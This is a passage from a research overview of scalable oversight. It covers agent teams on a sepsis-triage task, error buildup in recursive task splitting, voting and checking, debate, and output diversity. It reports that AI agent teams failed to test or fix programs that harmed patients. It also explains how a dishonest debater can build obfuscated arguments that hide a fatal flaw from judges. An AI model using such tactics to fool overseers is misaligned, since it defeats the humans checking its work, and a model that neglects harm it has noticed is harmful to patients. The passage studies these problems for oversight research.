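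The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

In the basic team, the manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each programmer. The programmers couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace and could all run the complete program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

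On another task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will act by testing a single agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

The researchers had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to attempt a repair when they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer kept to the assigned module, which is often what a user wants, but nobody took charge of the result.

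Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. The 84% figure may be somewhat too high because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

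Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but was unreliable overall. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy added a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the recommender task, this combination brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

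The two parts of this remedy seem to work differently. A safety lead made the team more likely to test and repair the program. The document had almost no effect on testing but seems to have made the programmers more cautious within their own modules.

All five models were from Anthropic, and the agents were building something rather than judging it. Still, an overseer who has to approve one clause of a contract is in much the same position as a programmer writing one module, and might not read the rest of the contract even if it is available. Appointing someone to check the whole makes sense for a small program, but is much harder when no one person can judge the work.

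## Recombining the answers without accumulating errors

Even when everyone who answers part of a split task is careful, a large tree of subtasks gives them many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil every answer that depends on it. An overseer therefore needs to know how quickly errors build up and what can stop them.

### How errors build up

Take a tree with d levels of splitting, in which every question above the leaves splits into b subquestions. Each leaf answer is right with probability p. Someone who receives b correct answers combines them correctly with probability c. Let r(d) be the chance that the answer at the top is right. With no splitting, r(0) = p. With d levels, all b answers from the level below have to be right, and so does the step that combines them:

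r(d) = c × r(d − 1)ᵇ

One level of splitting gives c × pᵇ. Applying the rule d times gives

r(d) = c^((bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1)) × p^(bᵈ)

The exponent of p is the number of leaves, and the exponent of c is the number of combining steps. A tree with three subquestions per question and four levels has 81 leaves and 40 combining steps, or 121 steps in all. If each step is right 99% of the time, the tree contains 1.2 errors on average, and the final answer is right with probability 0.99¹²¹, or about 0.30.

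The formula assumes that every answer matters, that errors occur independently, and that a wrong answer never leads back to a right one. The permutation task comes close to meeting these assumptions. If one lookup puts the person in the wrong seat, later correct moves can't bring them back, because people in different seats always move to different seats. In the transit comparison, a small mistake about maintenance costs will rarely change which design is cheaper, so the formula is too pessimistic there. It is also too optimistic in one respect, because it ignores any question the tree leaves out.

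### Voting on every step

A simple remedy is to have three copies of the model do each step separately and to pass on the answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, two or more copies go wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a correct final answer then rises from 0.30 to about 0.96, for three times as many calls to the model.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, though, because they have the same training and may all receive the same ambiguous question or incomplete timetable. Suppose half of each step's 1% error is common to all the copies. Voting removes nearly all of the independent half, but it can't help in the 0.5% of cases where every copy fails together. Each step is then right about 99.5% of the time, and the whole tree is right only about 54% of the time. Using a thousand copies per step would raise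 this to barely 55%.

| Levels of splitting | Steps | One answer per step | Three independent copies | Three copies, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 99% | 82% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 96% | 54% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 90% | 16% |

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out how much a correlated committee is worth. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, then n voters give a result about as steady as

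n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Correlation does not always ruin a vote. If each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong in every situation, a large enough majority still gets the answer right, and correlation only slows this down. But some situations may make most voters wrong together, and adding voters doesn't help in those.

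An overseer who sees three copies agree can't tell which situation this is. Voting is therefore more useful when the voters differ in a way that matters, such as having different sources of information. Voting also makes a system's answers less varied.

### Checking every step

The other remedy is to check each answer before it moves up the tree. Aksu measures the value of a check with two numbers. A check accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, and their ratio is Λ = β/α. The result that gives the paper its name is

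odds after acceptance = odds before × Λ

The odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A step that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. If a check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, Λ is 4, so the odds for an accepted answer rise to 396 to 1. One such check on each of the 121 steps would raise the tree's reliability from 30% to about 74%. Four independent checks per step would raise it to more than 99%.

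Aksu also proves that the number of checks per step grows slowly as the tree gets deeper. Adding a level triples the number of steps, so each step's error has to be three times smaller, and one more check per step with Λ = 4 is more than enough to achieve that. In the paper's example, each step of the 121-step tree is right 55% of the time before checking, and seven checks per step are enough for the whole tree to be right 99% of the time. Without checks, if the combining steps were right 90% of the time, reliability would fall to 15% after one level and 0.3% after two.

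These checks would require a lot of computation. If each check accepts 80% of right answers, only 21% of right answers would pass all seven. If 55% of the initial answers are right, the system would need about nine attempts at each step before one passed.

Aksu concludes that a recursive system can stay reliable at any depth only if a check with Λ above 1 exists. That is too strong, because the paper's own result on voting shows that votes can also correct a step when errors are independent. Both remedies depend on new information. Checks that all use the same evidence can't do better than the best possible decision from that evidence, so three assistants who reread a timetable that lacks the winter months will all miss the icy hill.

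It is also unclear how large Λ is when people judge real arguments. A rough estimate from Ought's film-review experiment puts Λ for whole arguments at about 10 under the most favourable settings, but only about 1.4 under the settings that let through nine false claims. Four independent checks with a Λ of 1.4 would together multiply the odds by less than four.

### A million steps without an error

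*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how long a task voting can keep free of errors under good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

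Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If a single answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

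pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues found for answers of normal length. A system that took the first answer every time would have practically no chance of finishing a million moves without an error. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would raise that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. In the experiment, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

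The errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason, and the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. To reduce these correlated errors, the system discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer was usually a sign of confused reasoning. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong. Discarding badly formatted answers worked better than repairing them, which suggests that a small visible fault can be a sign of a larger one.

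Splitting the task into single moves also keeps the cost of running the model down. If each call had to produce several moves, two copies would agree only if they matched on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

This is strong evidence that reliable execution is possible, but the task suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the models did not have to work out how to split the task. The position of the disks contained all the information needed for the next call. Each move had one right answer, and software could check whether two answers matched exactly. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and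 choose how large a lead to require before paying for the full run.

None of this holds for the transit comparison. Two sound passenger forecasts will differ in their numbers and wording, so someone has to decide whether they agree before anyone can count votes. Nobody can measure the error rate of a forecast for 20 years from now. Meyerson and colleagues separate execution from insight, and say it remains to be seen which tasks resist such a split. They have tried a version in which agents also propose ways to split a task and vote on them. This version gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with exact answers.

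They also suggest that tiny steps could make AI systems safer, because developers can limit what each agent sees and does. The steps would still have to add up to something acceptable, an assumption Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The errors discussed so far come from chance or shared habits. A model rewarded in training for persuading a judge might also choose a split that hides a mistake.

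Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but looked sound at every step. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say where the argument went wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

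A false answer can be split into many smaller claims of which only one is false. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime, and support this with 88 smaller claims that each whole number from 2 to 89 does not divide it. Only the claim about 83 is false, so a judge who checks one claim at random will miss the error 87 times out of 88.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an example. It is a 617-digit product of two large primes, too large for the honest debater to try every possible factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but would have to factor the number to know which claim to attack.

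The same trick works in logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, or the first if A is false. Each claim can be split again in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After ten levels, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

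For the physics problems, the dishonest debaters used a less strict method. They chose a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make. The subclaim would probably be true if their answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. They then argued for it in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

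The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. Judging each step carefully doesn't solve this, because 121 steps that are each 99% likely to be right support a conclusion that is only 30% likely. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

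Barnes and Christiano had already found a way to handle an easier kind of deception, in which every claim is true but together they suggest something false. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims support, and the honest debater could choose to debate that question. This lets debaters challenge the combining step like any other. It doesn't help when the combining step is sound and the error is in one of a thousand leaves.

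The honest debater could argue that the other side's argument is of this suspicious kind. That might work for RSA-2048, where the judge can learn that factoring is hard. In physics, the honest debater's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to explain to a judge who hasn't. Another response is to make both sides write out their full arguments in advance, which works only for arguments short enough to write out.

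Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't make it wrong. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. The problem also affects iterated amplification, where, according to a reply under their post, it takes the form of a split that includes questions the model can't answer. The model answers them anyway, and an overseer can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

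### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, gives probabilities for the answers. The prover then picks a subclaim and alleges that the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim next, and a human judgement decides the last round.

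The prover scores points for exposing the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. At each level, the estimator loses points if its latest probabilities are inconsistent with its previous one. The prover also earns some points if the estimator's opening estimate agrees with the prover's original claim.

Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one subclaim and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way one level further down, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

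The separate probabilities are not enough to judge the conclusion. If the ten subclaims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the estimator knows that one of them is false, so the probability that all ten are true is zero. The rules therefore require a probability for every combination of answers, or 1,024 probabilities for ten subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win and that a dishonest one can't gain much on average. The main conditions for the honest prover's guarantee are that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

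For example, if a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims, a single wrong answer overturns it, and ρ is 5. If all five are true and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, three answers have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is 5/3. The difference grows with depth. Over four levels, training needs on the order of ρ⁴ debates before it produces a useful signal, which is 625 debates for the first kind of argument and about eight for the second.

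The stability requirement rules out many mathematical proofs, because every step in them matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof-checking software could handle the mathematical parts, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, as in much of science. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the rules reject it. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, since the rules still don't accept false claims.

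The guarantees have other limits. They describe average results over many questions, so a particular verdict could still be wrong. The estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. One factor in the bound, q × 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. To show that a good estimator exists, the proof builds one from the true answers, but in practice training would have to find one without them.

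The main theorem in the first version also contained an error because of how it defined stability. A July 2026 revision corrected the error. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split tasks recursively. Geoffrey Irving thinks oversight experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect such arguments, so their absence from later results is only weak evidence that the problem has gone away. He wants more experiments designed to look for them.

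### Arguments that survive a few errors

Both versions of debate use two competing models. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, without assuming that it is honest. The method avoids the obfuscated arguments problem only for conclusions that stay the same when a small share of the underlying judgements change.

If a conclusion would stay the same after any change to 5% of the judgements behind it, a model defending a false conclusion has to give false answers for more than 5% of those judgements. A checker who tests 60 answers at random then has less than a 5% chance of finding no false ones. But if one false claim in 1,024 is enough to make the conclusion false, 60 random checks will find it only about 6% of the time.

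With *rewinding*, the checker saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking another, so the model can't adapt its answers to the other questions. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore. In one test, the checker consulted the judge about 76 times to verify calculations that would otherwise have required up to 67 million consultations. The judge was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, and the researchers had written out the whole calculation in advance. The method therefore makes robust arguments much easier to check, but it doesn't help anyone find them.

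Human checkers add another source of error because they sometimes object to correct answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews that end in rejection as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person wrongly objects to 1% of correct answers, a sound argument will survive 60 checks only 55% of the time. The best length for a review therefore depends on how tired and how expert the reviewer is. Several small checks can still work better than one large check if they are easier by enough to offset the added chances for error.

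### Combining uncertain answers that depend on each other

Most of these methods treat an answer to a subquestion as either right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for open-ended research, including research into whether an AI system is safe. One of their examples is the question of how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to whether a different model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Experts may disagree about the answer no matter how small the question is. If the overseer misjudges the experiment's relevance, every conclusion that relies on it may be wrong.

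Even good answers can be hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each of which gives some evidence that a new system is not scheming. Suppose the overseer starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, that it is not scheming. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave and add nothing else, they may give no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1. The estimated chance of scheming would then be 33% instead of 0.1%, even though no paper contains a mistake beyond its stated uncertainty.

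An overseer can spot some of these connections, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others are harder to see, such as when the AI systems that write the papers have the same weights and training, or the people who review them have the same blind spots. Three results can also depend on each other even if no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing how one landed and whether they match determines how the other landed.

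Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing scalable oversight methods can't combine answers like these satisfactorily. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the task, but the overseer would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Two debate methods partly address this problem. The 2020 debate rules covered a simple case, in which two claims each have an even chance of being true but can't both be true. The debater gives the first claim a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of zero assuming the first is true. The estimator in prover-estimator debate is more general because it gives a probability for every combination of answers within a split.

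Stability also limits the damage that correlated errors can do. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of five subclaims to be true, and each answer has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If all five answers fail together, it is wrong once in 100 cases, and no pattern of shared errors can make it wrong more than 1.67% of the time. Correlation therefore removes the benefit of having five answers, but doesn't make the conclusion much less reliable than a single answer. This holds only if the 1% error rate is right, and nobody knows whether it is for questions on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list systematic errors in human judgement as an unsolved problem for their rules.

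Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that assessors of safety-critical systems use to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also propose having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer results to combine. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much information the new studies had kept. A commenter on their paper suggests listing the assumptions and datasets that each project uses, so that reviewers can discount evidence that comes from the same source. All of these would help with connections that someone has noticed, but not with an assumption so common that nobody thinks to write it down.

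The transit comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale. The overseer reads separate conclusions on usefulness, cost and risk, which may all favour the same design. But if they all rely on the same passenger forecast, they are not independent reasons to choose it. The overseer could ask about the forecast separately and get the other answers twice, once assuming the forecast is right and once assuming far fewer people travel. If the preferred design changes, the decision depends mainly on the forecast, and further checks on the construction costs will add little.

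## How splitting and recursion change the range of answers

An overseer who runs the transit comparison with a high passenger forecast and then with a low one may get two different recommendations. Even with the same forecast, a model that splits the question afresh in each run may recommend different designs. Some of this variety is useful and some is error, so a designer has to know what the task calls for before trying to increase or remove it.

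### When answers should differ

*Output diversity* is how much the answers to one prompt differ in substance when the procedure runs many times. What counts as a difference in substance depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks into eight categories, each with its own account of what a user would find meaningfully different:

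| Kind of task | Example | What may usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which Spanish-speaking country is the largest? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
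| Facts about history or society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements, such as theme or tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day present? | The point of view |

To check these definitions, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half saw the definition for the category, and the other half relied on their own sense of what a user would notice. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The study was small and left out the mathematics problems, but it suggests the definitions match ordinary judgement fairly well.

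In the divisors example, nine is the only correct answer. A model can reach it by listing the divisors or by factoring 196 as 2² × 7². Variety in method helps an overseer here, because reaching nine by two different methods is better evidence than reaching it twice by the same method.

One request can call for both sameness and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should give the same facts about safe doses every time but also present a range of treatments. In the transit comparison, the estimated construction cost of a given design should not change from run to run, but residents may reasonably disagree about how much to spend now for the benefit of later generations. If 55% of them favour one design and a model recommends it every time, its answers leave out the views of the other 45%. Dhingra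 treats this kind of sameness as a failure to represent people fairly.

Dhingra also distinguishes variety across answers from variety within one answer. Ten runs might produce five recommendations for each design, or all ten might give the same balanced comparison, with the case for each. The second set has no output diversity, but an overseer who reads only one answer would learn more from it. Low diversity is therefore not always a fault, even on a contested question.

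### Measuring the range in bits

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a set of possible answers is. It is zero if the answer is always the same, 1 bit for two equally likely answers, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. Unequal shares lower it, so two answers with shares of 60% and 40% have 0.97 bits, and two with shares of 95% and 5% have 0.29 bits.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, use an identity from information theory to separate the variety that comes from a model's plans from the variety that comes from elsewhere:

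H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the plan or split, and Y is the answer. The three terms mean the following:

- H(Y|X) is the total entropy of the answers to one prompt, across all the plans the model might use.
- I(Y;Z|X) is the part that comes from using different plans. It measures how much, on average, knowing the plan narrows down the answer.
- H(Y|X,Z) is the entropy that remains once the plan is fixed, averaged over the plans. It includes random differences in wording.

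Suppose a model chooses among four equally likely plans for a report on the transit designs. Each plan leads to different content, which the model can word in two equally likely ways. This gives eight equally likely reports, so the total entropy is 3 bits, with 2 from the choice of plan and 1 from the wording. If a developer fixes the plan, only the two wordings remain, and the total falls to 1 bit.

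Now suppose the model again chooses among all four plans, but it ignores part of what they say, so that each pair of plans leads to the same content. Two contents with two wordings each make four equally likely reports, or 2 bits:

| Case | Bits from plans | Bits from wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plans with different contents | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One fixed plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four plans, with each pair leading to the same content | 1 | 1 | 2 |

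In the last case, the choice of plan still has an entropy of 2 bits, but only 1 bit appears in the reports. The fraction of the plans' variety that reaches the answer, which Zhang and colleagues call the transmission score, is therefore one half.

These totals depend on which answers count as the same. If an overseer counted two wordings of the same content as one report, the totals would be 2, 0 and 1 bits. A developer could therefore raise the measured entropy by making a model's choice of words more random, without producing any new ideas.

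A fixed split can widen the range of answers compared with using no plan. The identity does not rule this out, because it only compares one plan with a mixture of plans. Suppose a model without a plan recommends the cheaper of two transit designs in 95% of runs because it rarely considers flooding. With a fixed list of subquestions that includes flooding, it might recommend each design half the time. The entropy of its recommendations would rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, even though every run used the same list. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single fixed outline gave less variety than no outline, but these were open-ended writing tasks, in which an outline settles much of the content in advance.

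### What widens the range

Varying the split is the most direct way to widen the range of answers. Zhang and colleagues describe two automatic methods. In one, a model is told to write a batch of outlines in a single call and make them as different as possible. In the other, the model lists dimensions on which answers could vary, such as tone and perspective, and options for each. A program then builds each outline from one option per dimension, picking the combination that differs most from those already chosen. For the transit comparison, the dimensions might be whose needs come first, how far ahead to look and which risk to examine most closely.

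Independent subtasks also widen the range, because their options multiply. Suppose a model designs a transit system by choosing a route layout, a type of vehicle and a fare system in separate subtasks, with four options for each. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible designs, or 6 bits of entropy if the choices are independent and every option is equally likely. If every run uses the same fare system, 16 designs remain, or 4 bits. If the route layout determines both of the other choices, there are four designs, or 2 bits.

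These figures are upper limits on the useful variety. Some of the 64 designs make no sense, such as those that combine ticket gates at station entrances with trams that stop in the street, and a careful overseer would reject them when combining the parts. The form of the final answer also limits variety. If the question is which of two finished designs to build, the verdict can have at most 1 bit of entropy, however much the answers to the subquestions vary. Sixty-four different sets of reasons could all support the same design, and an overseer who reads only the verdict would not see how they differ.

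On a task with one correct answer, the same multiplication produces errors. If each of three subtasks has one right answer and three plausible wrong ones, 63 of the 64 combinations contain at least one mistake.

Deliberate randomness can still help on such tasks if something checks the result. In the shortest-path task that Christiano and colleagues used, a randomly chosen neighbouring point could give H an alternative when the model kept making the same poor suggestion. H then kept only one of the two, so the added variety improved the answer but did not last beyond that choice.

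### What narrows the range

A fixed template gives every run the same list of considerations. The answers to the listed questions can still vary, but a consideration missing from the template will rarely appear in any of them. The same can happen without an explicit template if one planner supplies all the examples from which a model learns to write subquestions, because the model will tend to generate that planner's questions for every city.

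Shared context is harder to notice. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents that discuss a topic, after which an editor turns the discussion into a research proposal. The agents have different roles, such as a sceptic, but each one reads the discussion so far before adding to it. Chen and colleagues found that this contact draws the agents' ideas together, especially in groups with a senior leader, and they call the effect *structural coupling*. Similarly, if the first assistant in the transit comparison writes that cost is the main concern, the others may focus on cost, whatever their roles.

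Using separate copies of the model, as Christiano and colleagues do, limits this kind of contact. But an alarming first answer about construction risks could still lead H to devote the remaining questions to construction.

Fully separate copies can also make inconsistent assumptions. The branches on cost and usefulness have to assume the same number of passengers, or the overseer will compare a small system's costs with a large system's benefits. A designer can avoid this by sharing one passenger forecast within each run and changing it between runs. Choosing among four equally likely forecasts could add up to 2 bits of variety across runs while keeping each run consistent.

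Summarising also narrows the range of answers. If the combining step follows a fixed rule, its output can't vary more than its input and often varies much less. For example, a summary that reports only whether a design is over budget reduces the 64 possible designs to two results. Some losses affect the same people every time. If assistants collect complaints from eight groups of passengers and the summary lists the three most common, a problem that affects only wheelchair users may be missing from every summary, even if an assistant reports it in every run. When a model writes the summary, its random choices can add some variety but won't reliably restore what it left out.

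Voting keeps only the most common answer, so it removes occasional errors from a tree of subtasks but discards minority views along with them.

### Training on the majority again and again

The effect of a vote grows if a developer trains the model on the winning answers and then repeats the process. Suppose a model recommends design A in 60% of runs and design B in the other 40%. In each round, the developer takes five answers, keeps the majority answer, does this many times, and trains the model to reproduce the results. Design A wins a vote if at least three of the five answers favour it. The chance of this in the first round is

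10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

After training, the model recommends A 68% of the time, and the next round starts from there:

| Round | Share for A | Share for B | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.28 |

A fourth round would leave B with about 0.1%. These illustrative figures assume that the five answers are independent and that the model imitates the results exactly. If the answers are correlated, the range usually narrows more slowly. If all five always agree, voting changes nothing, and A stays at 60%.

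Without any outside help, the process raises accuracy from 60% to 95% if A is the right answer, but lowers it from 40% to 5% if B is. If the question is about values and 60% of residents prefer A, the process nearly erases the minority's view, so someone who consulted the final model would have little reason to suspect that the city was divided.

Sampling more answers per vote would not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority can be wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that a less common answer wins by chance, or the model's most common answer may be wrong. A larger sample makes the first problem rare but can't correct the second. With 101 answers per vote instead of five, A would win about 98% of votes in the first round, whether or not it was right.

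*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes reinforcing a majority answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. With a large sample and a minimum share of 75%, this rule would reinforce neither answer to the transit question, and both designs would survive. With only five answers, however, 42% of samples would split 4–1 or 5–0, and A would win 79% of those. If the developer trained only on these clear results, A's share would move towards 79%, higher than the 68% it reaches when 3–2 results also count. A large majority for a wrong answer would also pass the test, whatever the sample size.

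Outside evidence can interrupt the process. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives answers more weight in the vote if they pass a check with a software tool. In mathematics, this can let a correct minority answer win, but no tool can verify which transit design a city should prefer.

Narrowing also makes later corrections harder. When B has a 40% share, at least one of five answers will recommend it 92% of the time. Once B's share has dropped to 5%, the chance is only 23%, so a better judge who arrived after three rounds would usually see only A. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) similarly argues for keeping variation during training, because it leaves more candidates for later votes.

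### Imitating answers and maximising a reward

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model imitated single answers from the amplified overseer, not the winners of a vote. If the overseer recommends A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, a model that imitates it perfectly will recommend them in the same proportions. The narrowing in the table comes from the vote and would not occur if the developer trained on one randomly chosen answer each time.

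Imitation protects rare answers because of how training measures error. The usual penalty for each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. If the overseer sometimes recommends B, a model that gives B zero probability receives an infinite penalty. *TMPO* (2026) contrasts this with the opposite comparison, which averages over the model's own answers. That measure doesn't directly penalize a model that stops giving one of the good answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that ordinary reward training works in this second way and therefore tends to settle on one answer.

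A model trained by imitation learns only the range of answers it is shown. If the overseer uses the same template every time, that range will be narrow, and the model will copy it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a large loss of variety in a model trained on the reasoning of just two teacher models. A developer can also lose the range after training by always taking the model's most likely answer. If the model would give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, this method returns A every time.

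Suppose instead that the model trains on a reward, and the overseer gives A 6 points and B 4. A model that recommends A 60% of the time and B 40% earns an average of 5.2, while one that always recommends A earns 6. Training therefore pushes the model towards recommending only A. It would still do so if B earned 5.9, though more weakly. If A and B are both good answers to an open-ended question, the model would then lose a good alternative that scored only 0.1 points less.

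The range of answers can narrow even when two answers earn the same score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) points out that the push towards an answer during training depends on how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B each score 1 while C scores 0. The average score is 0.8, so A and B are both 0.2 above average. In a simplified model of training, the push is an answer's share multiplied by its distance above the average, which is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. By the time C has fallen to 2%, A has risen to about 73% and B has fallen to about 25%. Without C, A and B would both score the average, and their shares would not change in this calculation.

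Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the model gives that answer. In theory, the shares then settle in proportion to the rewards, so scores of 6 and 4 would produce shares of 60% and 40%. But a bad answer that scored 1 alongside them would also keep a share of about 9%, which may be acceptable for riddles but not for painkiller doses.

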